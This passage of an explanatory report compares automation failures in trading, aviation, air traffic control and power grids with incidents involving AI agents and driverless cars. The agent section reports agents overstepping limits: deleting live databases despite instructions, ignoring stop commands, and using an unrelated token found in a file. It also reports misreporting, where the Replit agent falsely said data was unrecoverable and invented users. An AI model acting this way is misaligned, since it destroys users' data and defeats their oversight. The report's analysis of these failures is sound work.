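Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading volume in listed American shares. Its order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent these to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the router ran code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains how this happened.

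The old code, Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counting function elsewhere in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg would still stop. Knight later wrote new code to replace Power Peg for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August 2012, and reused the order flag that had switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a second person to check. When orders with that flag reached the eighth server, Power Peg started and sent child orders without checking whether the parent order was complete.

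From 8:01 that morning, an internal system emailed a group of Knight's staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled", and 97 of these emails had arrived by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions build up in one account but could not quickly find the source, because the account collected trades of several kinds. Their monitoring tool gave no alarms and did not display the account's limit, so anyone watching had to know the limit already. The tool also fell behind in heavy trading, so the trading caused by the fault made its figures less accurate.

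Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty router, so its technology staff looked for the cause while the orders continued. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and orders with the reused flag then set off Power Peg on those servers as well. The earlier version was safe only as long as no order carried the flag, so going back to it, usually a sensible fallback, spread the problem. A company that replaces a malfunctioning AI agent with last month's version could make the same mistake if the agent's permissions or instructions have changed since.

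In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. The trades left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and short positions of another $3.15 billion. The account that collected these trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any system that could stop an order. A separate rule capped order prices but did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 had. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

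Knight could have built an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups already had one for some strategies. In a smaller accident in October 2011, a Knight trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million after using leftover test data to quote prices. The firm fixed that system but did not check whether others could also send erroneous orders.

According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The SEC's account of the sequence of events rests on technical detail that would be hard to dispute. Its view that a simple double-check could have prevented the accident is plausible but less certain, because a second technician can also miss a server.

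### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which affected how the aircraft handled in rare conditions. Boeing also added a control program, MCAS, that tilted the tail's horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS took this angle from a single sensor, so it could not distinguish a dangerously steep angle from a false reading.

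On 29 October 2018, a misaligned sensor gave a false reading on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. All 189 people on board died. *Case Study Lion Air 610*, by the pilot James Albright (2019), reports that Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board.

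The pilots were the monitors, and the false reading gave them several problems at once. It set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and made the captain's speed and altitude displays disagree with the first officer's. Nothing on the displays identified MCAS, which Boeing had not described in the pilots' manual. The Lion Air captain trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times, and MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds after each correction. Shortly before the crash, he handed control to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed, and the first officer's inputs were too small.

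Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. The Lion Air pilots took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that this assumption was incorrect. They also found that Boeing had not examined repeated false activations. If pilots were certain to correct the fault within three seconds, it would be only a nuisance, and one sensor would be enough. Boeing had accordingly classed it as "major", two grades below catastrophic. Process engineers make a similar assumption when they enter a 0.1 probability of failure for every operator's response, although theirs allows for some failures.

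As a fallback, pilots could use two switches to cut power to the motor that moves the stabiliser, then trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand. This procedure had worked the night before the Lion Air crash, when a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft. They used the switches with help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit and flew on to Jakarta. In their log entry, they did not report that the stick shaker had activated or that they had used the switches, so the next crew did not learn of either.

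After that crash, Boeing reminded airlines of the procedure. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but their aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft hit the ground about six minutes after take-off. The procedure for preventing such a dive works at low speed but can fail once the aircraft is diving fast.

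Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed. Ethiopia's final report emphasised MCAS. America's NTSB accepted that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report had said too little about the crew, who left the engines at take-off power. The power setting matters to the fallback because the resulting high speed made the trim wheel so hard to turn. Both sides may be right. The crew left the engines at high power because they were dealing with other problems, and designers should expect that in an emergency.

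The Indonesian report on the 737 Max crash has 322 pages and 89 findings and names no single cause, according to Bellamy (2019) in Aviation Today. The document also covers poor reporting by pilots, gaps in training and weak oversight of the aircraft's certification. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *737 Max crash report finds blame* (2019) quotes Boeing's assurance that its software changes would prevent the conditions in the crash from ever happening again. The revised MCAS compares readings from two sensors and acts only once each time it detects a steep angle.

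### UK air traffic control, 28 August 2023

At 8:32 on a public holiday, the computer that prepares flight plans for British controllers received one for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. About 20 seconds later, the computer and its backup had both shut down. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, traces the fault to two places with the same identifying code.

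The software has to work out which part of a route lies in UK airspace. The airline's plan was correct, and Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added extra waypoints to it as usual. The software first found where the flight would enter UK airspace. It then looked for an exit waypoint that was also in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates that Eurocontrol had added. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan also contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, much earlier on the route. The software accepted the match and placed the exit from UK airspace long before the entry.

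Under a second rule for impossible results like this, the computer disconnected itself and raised an alarm so that no corrupt data could reach the controllers. NATS, which runs UK air traffic control, defends this design, arguing that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. The backup then received the same plan and did the same. It had its own room, power supply and data feed, but its hardware and software were identical to the main computer's because it was mainly meant to cover hardware failures.

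The monitors did not miss anything, because the alarm told them immediately that the system had stopped. What they lacked was somebody who could find out why:

| Time | Whom NATS involved |
|---|---|
| 8:32 | The engineer on site, who began checks and tried a restart at 8:59 |
| 9:06 | A specialist on call at home, who tried to fix the system remotely |
| 10:12 | The specialist agreed to come in, and arrived at 11:47 |
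| 11:53 | A design expert, who did not recognise the fault message |
| 12:39 | The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft |

Restarting the computer could not help because the faulty plan was still at the front of a queue in another system. Each time the computer reconnected, that system sent the plan again and the computer shut down again. The queueing system had no function for removing a message after repeated failures. The manufacturer's engineers knew how the two systems worked together and estimate that they had a solution within 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

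The fallback was to type in flight plans by hand. Staff could enter about 60 an hour, while the computer handles 700 to 800 at busy times. Controllers also had four hours of stored plans, but these became less accurate as flights changed. NATS therefore used its typists mainly to update the plans of aircraft already in the air and asked Eurocontrol to hold other flights on the ground. It allowed 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 by about 12:30 and only 30 from 13:00. It lifted the last restriction at 18:03. The failure affected over 700,000 people, some of them for days, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

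No safety incident resulted, which the panel rightly calls a significant achievement. The shutdown and the manual procedure achieved their designers' main aim, safety, but service suffered. A company that judges its fallback only on safety could accept one that stops nearly all its work.

According to the times in the table, the system was running again 1 hour and 48 minutes after the call to the manufacturer. If that call had come at 9:06, together with the one to the specialist, the system might have been back by 10:54, six minutes before the restrictions began. This estimate is optimistic, because by the time of the actual call NATS's engineers had ruled out several causes, which saved the manufacturer time. At 9:06 they also had every reason to think that a restart would work.

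NATS calculated that it would need about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, to type in enough flight plans to replace 80% of the computer's capacity in the busy months. Even if they had prevented the entire loss, they would have been worth the money only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also expected them to make more errors. The panel accepted that hiring them was not justified, but recommended matching the number of engineers on site to the volume of traffic.

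NATS's design document required the software to handle duplicate waypoints, but the manufacturer missed this requirement in the coding. A tester working from the document could have deliberately written a test for the case. NATS and the manufacturer both maintained that nobody could reasonably have found the defect beforehand, since the system had processed over 15 million plans without triggering it. Random testing would have been impractical, because if one plan in 15 million triggered the defect, testers would need about 45 million plans for a 95% chance of finding it.

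A test that NATS ran in June 2024, after the panel had finished, weakened the defence further. It showed that the software's original 2018 version would have passed the plan to a person and continued processing the others. The manufacturer had rewritten the software in 2021 for a change in Scottish airspace, and the new version lacked the check that did this. NATS had not known that the check existed.

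### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on a mild spring day, in the most severe European blackout for over 20 years. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, identifies it as the first caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it and push the voltage up. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it and bring the voltage down.

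Two rules turned a rise in voltage into a blackout in Spain. The first made wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 megawatts (MW) would absorb only ten at 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. The second rule was overvoltage protection, which disconnects a generator above a set voltage to protect its equipment. This is sensible for any one plant, but a plant that disconnects also stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises for its neighbours and they disconnect too. Perrow's theory suggests that many plants following the same rule will reach its limit together, and in Spain they did so within seconds.

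Spain had also left little margin for voltage to rise. Its grid could run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, while generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report, some plants had set their protection to trip below the required voltage, and some disconnected without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

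The grid's operators were alert that morning but had been dealing with a different problem, oscillations in power flows that began at 12:03 and again at 12:19. They damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which left the lines less heavily loaded and raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage dipped during the oscillations. The operators switched the reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of reactor capacity was connected. According to pv magazine, they also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators supplied.

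| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise; large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
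| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Only 24 seconds passed between the transformer's disconnection and the loss of the lines to France, too little time for any operator to decide on a remedy and carry it out. The incident scale that European grid operators use was also too slow. It counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, but the voltage in Spain was more than 10% too high for 16 seconds, according to the extract from the final report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

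In Spain, the grid's automatic fallback worked as designed but did not help. It disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls, on the assumption that there is too little generation. But the generators were disconnecting because the voltage was too high, and removing customers reduces the load on the lines, which if anything raises the voltage further.

Restarting a dead grid requires power stations that can start without outside electricity, known as black-start plants. Attempts to build up the grid from such plants failed in six Spanish areas, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators there had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. Portugal's two black-start plants succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts had failed (ENTSO-E, 2025, first chronology). Local network companies and generators lost voice communications, but the national grid operators did not.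 Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00, more than 15 hours after a collapse that had taken under 90 seconds. The expert panel wants realistic black-start tests every three years.

In its own report, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued that some generators had not absorbed reactive power as the regulations required, and that its reactors had worked correctly but could not make up for this. The panel's findings partly support the company, since several conventional plants reached the required value less than 75% of the time. But Red Eléctrica also stated that it planned each day on the assumption that all generators complied, and an operator that relies on compliance needs to check it. The panel also criticized the voltage limits and the hand-switched reactors. It did not assign liability. Red Eléctrica had a representative on the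 panel (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*), although experts from unaffected countries led the work.

### Qantas Flight 32, 4 November 2010

The other four accidents are on record because the protections failed. On Qantas Flight 32, an engine blew apart and the crew recovered. A turbine disc burst about four minutes after the Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. Fragments went through the wing, punctured fuel tanks and cut wiring to many systems.

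The A380's computers display a message and a procedure for each fault. This works well for one fault at a time, but here dozens of systems were damaged together. David Evans, one of the pilots, later counted 43 messages in the first minute, a much higher rate than at Milford Haven. The crew needed about 50 minutes to work through the initial procedures.

The pilots first made sure that the aircraft would still fly, then stayed within reach of the airport while they dealt with the messages. They skipped a procedure that would have moved fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance, because they did not trust the damaged fuel system. Their first calculation of the landing distance gave no result. After they corrected some overly cautious entries, it showed that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres of runway to spare. They landed less than two hours after take-off. One engine would not shut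 down and fuel was leaking near hot brakes, so they kept the passengers on board until firefighters had made the area safer, and no one was hurt.

The crew had advantages that few human monitors have. Five pilots were in the cockpit, two more than usual, because one captain was checking the flight's captain and another was supervising the check. The damage was severe but did not get worse quickly, so the situation was not tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews each had two pilots, and an automatic system kept acting against them. Flight 32 shows that people can cope with a flood of messages, though anyone who studied only crashes might conclude that they never can. Because the circumstances differed, it doesn't show that a good crew could have saved the Lion Air and Ethiopian aircraft.

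### What investigations can show

| Case | Rule and unexpected condition | What monitors saw | What the fallback did | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Old code could no longer tell when an order was complete | 97 unread emails, then unexplained positions | Removing the new code spread the fault | 4 million trades in 45 minutes |
| Boeing 737 MAX | MCAS acted on one false sensor reading | Several warnings, none naming MCAS | Worked once; the trim wheel was too hard to turn at high speed | Crashes 13 and about 6 minutes after take-off |
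| UK air traffic control | One code stood for two places | An immediate alarm, but no explanation | Identical backup failed; manual entry was safe but slow | Both systems stopped in 20 seconds; nearly 6 hours to restart |
| Iberian blackout | Disconnecting generators raised the voltage further | Oscillations, then a rise too fast to correct | Load shedding addressed the wrong problem; several black starts failed | 24 seconds to lose the lines to France; over 15 hours to restore the grid |
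| Qantas Flight 32 | Procedures for single faults met dozens at once | 43 messages in a minute | Crew kept flying, chose among procedures and landed | Under 2 hours, no injuries |

Investigators are best at establishing the order of events and how each failure happened. In each of the four accidents, they traced a link between the failure of one protection and the failure of another, which is good evidence of common-cause failure. Knight's surge of trades slowed the tool that staff used to monitor it. The sensor that gave false readings to MCAS also set off the warnings that distracted the pilots. The British air traffic control backup ran the same software as the main system, and the blackout cut off telephones that people needed to restore power.

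The fact that every protection failed in an accident does not show that the failures shared a cause. Suppose a monitor and a fallback each fail on one fault in ten, independently of each other. Out of 1,000 faults, ten will get past both. Investigators who study those ten accidents will find that both protections failed every time, as they would if the failures shared a cause. They can tell the two explanations apart only by establishing how each protection failed.

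Accident reports also seldom record how often the same protections worked. The Lion Air crew who recovered the night before would probably have received little attention if the next flight had landed safely. The figure of 15 million British flight plans is unusual because it gives a total to compare with the failure, but it counts ordinary plans. Judging the backup requires knowing how many times the main computer had failed and the backup had taken over, and the CAA's panel does not give that number.

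Hindsight also distorts the evidence. Knight's 97 emails look like a clear warning to anyone who knows what followed, but the SEC order does not record how many similar emails staff received on mornings when nothing went wrong. If there were hundreds, ignoring them was a reasonable habit. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney measured how knowing the outcome affects judgement by asking 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in real cases. Some read a version in which the patient's injury was temporary, and others read one in which it was permanent. Reviewers were much less likely to call the same care appropriate when the injury was permanent. The Qantas pilots benefited from the same bias. If the unbalanced aircraft had gone out of control, their decision to leave the fuel alone would probably look like a failure to follow procedure.

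Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by testing what would have happened under different conditions. The Iberian panel did this by simulating the collapse with different settings. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the collapse. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* emphasises that much higher inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators, would not have kept the grid synchronised with the rest of Europe. This matters for what Spain should buy, because commentators had blamed a lack of inertia. The results still depend on the model and its data, and the panel never learned why some of the small wind and solar plants had disconnected.

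The panel also recommended that grid operators investigate every time a generator disconnects unexpectedly during normal operation, even if it causes no trouble. This would let them find faulty protection settings before the next emergency. They would also learn how often disconnections are harmless, which they cannot learn by investigating blackouts.

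## Incident reports on AI systems at work

Most accounts of AI systems failing at work come from users, journalists and the companies that made or ran the software, not from official investigators. They are less thorough than accident investigations, but they give some idea of whether AI systems fail the way older automation does. The cases here come from ordinary use, although in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that agents they were testing had reached the systems of outside organisations.

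### A safe stop that injured a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at almost 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her 20 feet.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two reports Cruise commissioned. The car's software mistook the impact for a side collision, so the car began to pull over instead of staying where it was. According to Cruise, a map error contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but by then the car was moving. It stopped after 8.8 seconds only because it detected a slipping wheel, and otherwise it might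 have dragged the woman up to 100 feet.

Pulling over was meant to be the safe fallback, but it caused harm, and the monitors joined too late to prevent it. The Boeing 737 MAX failed in a similar way, when software acted on a false reading faster than people could correct it. Before that, the car had sped up towards the crossing because a machine-learning model predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time, and had then lost track of her. AI therefore contributed to the accident, but the failure was mostly of an old kind, a fixed response to a wrong input.

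Koopman argues that a car should wait for remote staff before moving after a collision. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the lane quickly because it had been criticised for stranded cars that blocked traffic. Waymo's cars had the opposite problem in the 2025 blackout, when they waited for an answer and blocked the road. A car therefore needs different ways to stop safely in different situations, and has to recognise which one it is in.

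The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, saw and heard much of what happened. Yet Cruise first classified the crash as minor, and its crisis team did not establish that the car had dragged the pedestrian until 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not told the regulator about the dragging. Cruise stopped driving nationwide and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved Cruise's work into its driver-assistance programme.

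### Written instructions that did not hold

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from written requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor, was using it to build a prototype and had told it to make no further changes. Tom's Hardware reported that on the ninth day he found the agent had deleted the live database. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, reports that 1,206 records of executives were lost and that the agent had invented 4,000 users.

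The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and it worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced. Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes, as The Stack pointed out. Lemkin thought the agent either had made up its answer or did not know about the option, according to Fortune (2025). Replit has not published logs that would settle this.

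The agent ignored the written rule, and because it could reach live data, nothing else prevented the deletion. The fallback worked, but a less stubborn user might never have tried it. Unlike a faulty gauge, which can mislead an operator about one quantity, an agent can give a plausible false answer about anything, including whether the damage it caused can be repaired. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, an agent that ignores an instruction could damage only the development copy.

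In February 2026, an AI agent also violated a written instruction from Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, whose work is making AI do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her own computer, to sort her email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026), but on her real inbox it started deleting emails. She sent two messages telling it to stop, and when neither worked, she ran to the computer and ended the process.

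Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that the real inbox was too large. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. When a long session reaches that limit, the agent's software compresses the earlier text, and this is apparently how Yue's instruction was lost. She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and wondered whether she had missed one.

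If Yue is right, AI changed this failure too, because the agent lost a rule as its workload grew, whereas a plant's pressure limit stays in place when the plant gets busy. The monitor did not fail, since Yue noticed the problem at once, but her stop command went to the same agent that was already ignoring her. Ending the process worked because it didn't depend on the agent. The weeks of testing had given false reassurance because the fault appeared only at full scale, as with Microsoft's load tests on weaker machines.

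### Permissions wider than the job

In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs went down in one region. There are two accounts of the cause. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave such tools the same permissions as the engineer using them, and that nobody had required the usual approval from a second person.

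Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a wrongly set access role, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It stressed that the fault affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had enquired about it. It did not address what Kiro had deleted or how long the interruption lasted. It also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false". It had earlier told the newspaper that there was a second incident, but not in a service that customers use.

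The two accounts of the December outage are compatible, because the access role made the deletion possible and the agent chose to delete. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but most engineers would probably have hesitated before deleting a live environment to fix a fault. AI therefore seems to have made the failure more likely without changing the kind of failure. Amazon now requires a second engineer to review access to live systems, which should help whichever account is closer to the truth.

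Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, lost his database in early 2026 and described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and keeps a file listing what it manages. Because of a set-up mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified which resources were real (Fortune, 2026). Once Claude had the right file, it ran a command that removed everything the file listed, including 2.5 years of records and the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon's support staff restored the data in about a day.

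Terraform can show its planned changes before it makes them. The discussion thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026) quotes a passage from Grigorev's post showing that he had let the agent both plan and apply the changes without reviewing the plan himself. He had given up his role as monitor, and one command removed both the data and the backup. A person who ran that command with the same file would have got the same result, so the AI was involved in the failure but not essential to it.

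Car rental firms use PocketOS's software to manage bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, described how a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment on 24 April 2026 when it ran into a problem with a password or key. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database in a single call. The whole episode took nine seconds, which left no time for a monitor to react.

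Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it allowed deletions. AI changed how the failure came about, because the agent found a credential that nobody had meant it to have, whereas an ordinary script uses only the credentials its author gives it. The Daily WTF, a site about programming blunders, claims that the PocketOS team had turned off approval requests, but neither Crane nor the hosting company, Railway, confirms this.

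Crane also printed what he calls the agent's confession, in which it lists the safety rules it broke. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a language model can explain a mistake plausibly without describing its real cause.

Crane's post is out of date on the backups. When he wrote it, Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover the data, and he had gone back to a three-month-old copy. His customers had no record of who was arriving to collect cars. Mahmoud Abdelwahab later wrote for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company had recovered everything. Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. At the time, deletions through Railway's website took 48 hours to become final, while those through its programming interface took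 effect at once. Railway has since given both the same 48-hour delay, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all recovered their data by methods they had not known about or had reason to doubt. The backups were better than they had seemed, but a fallback is of little help in the first hours if nobody knows how to use it, and rental firms still spent a Saturday without their bookings.

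### Does the harm lie in single steps or in their sum?

In the essay that also covers the Replit case, Kida Huang argues that people supervise AI agents at the wrong level. A user states a task in ordinary language, and the software then asks permission for single operations, such as running a command. But the harm lies in the combined outcome of many operations. A record might show 47 approvals, each reasonable, without showing their combined effect. Huang adds that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not specify at which of these levels.

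Huang applies this argument to the incidents involving Replit, Amazon and Yue's email. All six incidents can test it. If it is right, no check on a single operation would have prevented the harm.

| Case | What did the damage | A single check that could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | One manoeuvre after the collision | Wait for remote staff before moving |
| Replit | Deletion of the live database | No access to live data during development |
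| Amazon | Deletion of an environment | A second engineer's approval |
| Yue's email | Many small deletions | A block on deleting, set in the mail account |
| DataTalks.Club | One command, after a series of small mistakes | Deletion protection on the database |
| PocketOS | One call | A token limited to web addresses |

Only the email case clearly involves small harms adding up, and even there a fixed block on deletion would have worked, because Yue did not want the agent to delete anything yet. The DataTalks.Club case fits Huang's description of how trouble develops. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* calls it a chain of "small, reasonable-sounding decisions". But the last step was destructive in itself, and software could have blocked it. These incidents therefore support a narrower conclusion than Huang's: the agents could carry out single operations far more powerful than the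 task required.

The argument is stronger for work in which no single step is dangerous. Suppose an agent may pay refunds of up to £10 and wrongly pays £10 to each of 5,000 customers. Every payment is within the limit, so checking them individually would not catch the £50,000 loss, but a cap on the daily total would. Such losses may also be under-reported because they are less dramatic than a deleted database.

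Huang favours a proposal from Google DeepMind that people should hand over a task only if software can verify its outcome. This is difficult because the check must also cover everything that was supposed to stay the same. The agent at PocketOS was supposed to get a test environment working, and it might have passed a check of that outcome alone after deleting the live database.

Huang incorrectly claims, as supporting evidence, that Amazon required engineers to use its AI tool for at least 80% of their weekly work. The Financial Times reported a much weaker target, that 80% of developers should use AI for coding at least once a week.

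### People who make the calls that an agent cannot

In September 2026, Meta tested a fallback that worked, at least by the company's own figures. Its personal agent, Muse, can phone businesses to book a haircut or ask for a quote, but some businesses hang up when they hear an AI. For half of its employees, Meta let Muse pass these requests to trained contractors, who made the calls themselves. An executive wrote that in some tests this could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*. She said the success rate for the AI alone was lower but gave no exact figure, and the number of calls is not public.

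The contractors had an easier job than most people who take over from automation. They started each call from the beginning, so they did not have to work out what the agent had already done. Nothing got worse while they dialled, and they stayed in practice because making calls was their ordinary work.

Employees objected to the test because contractors might see private information, and one found a racist reference by a contractor in the transcript of his call. The executive admitted that Meta should have told staff properly beforehand, and withdrew the feature for the time being. A Meta spokesperson described the overall response from employees as "overwhelmingly positive".

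Google used people in a similar way for Duplex, its earlier calling system. According to 2019 figures cited by Shivam in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, about a quarter of calls started with a human caller and people had to step in on 15% of the rest, so about 36% of calls involved a person. Such a fallback gets expensive as a service grows. If a million users each wanted one call a week, and 15% of the calls needed a person for ten minutes, the company would need about 625 full-time callers.

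### What the reports leave out

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because the companies have not published how often their agents ran without trouble. Five deleted databases would be alarming in 50,000 sessions where an agent could reach live data, a rate of one in 10,000, but would matter far less in 500 million. The cases that become public are also unusual, because a safety researcher losing control of her own agent is more newsworthy than an engineer restoring a file.

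American companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles under a federal order, and NHTSA cites two such reports among its reasons for investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. A company whose coding agent deletes a database usually has no comparable duty. The public learned of the software cases because users posted about them or employees talked to a newspaper. Required reports can also be incomplete, and Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA on the October crash left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

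Incident databases compile published reports and can preserve their mistakes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. According to the AI Incident Database, Yue's agent "tried" to delete her emails, but TechBriefly reported that it deleted more than 200. The AI Incident Database also collects several articles on the Amazon outage, but at least one only repeats the Financial Times, so they are not all independent confirmation.

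Independent inquiry is rare too. Amazon has never released its internal report on the December outage, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* noted. Cruise published its two reports, which is why its crash is the best documented of these cases. But the law firm that wrote the main report also had Cruise and General Motors as clients, as Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out, and Cruise blacked out parts of the technical report. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favorably as possible. Press coverage did not make up for this. The programmer Dan Luu compared five news stories with the main report and suspected that four were written by people who had not read it.

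Companies could fill some of these gaps from their own records. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It could test that claim by publishing how many changes engineers and agents each made to live systems in a year, how risky those changes were, and how many caused an interruption.

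## Studies of remedies

Replit, Amazon and Railway all changed their systems after an agent deleted something it should not have, but the changes alone do not prove that the systems improved. Hospitals, stock exchanges and airlines have tested some of their own remedies. The best of these studies count injuries or accidents, but most measure something easier to count.

### Fewer alarms

Hospitals can reduce alarms by changing the default settings of their monitors to widen a limit, lengthen the delay before an alarm sounds, or silence one type of alarm. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* describes an intensive care unit that had done all three. The unit silenced alarms for a common kind of early heartbeat, lowered the oxygen limit from 90% to 88%, and lengthened the delay from 10 seconds to 15.

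Becker's Hospital Review's *Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms by 89%* reports that weekly audible alarms on one unit fell from 87,823 to 9,967. The hospital widened the limits for heart rate, then raised the remaining heart-rate alarms from warnings to crises, which require an immediate response. When it extended the new defaults to all 310 beds with remote heart monitoring, alarms fell by 60%, according to ECRI, an organisation that evaluates medical equipment. The hospital attributed no adverse events to the changes on the first unit, but this is weak evidence of safety because emergencies are rare. If staff had responded to 30 emergencies in a row without missing one, their true miss rate could still be as high as one in ten.

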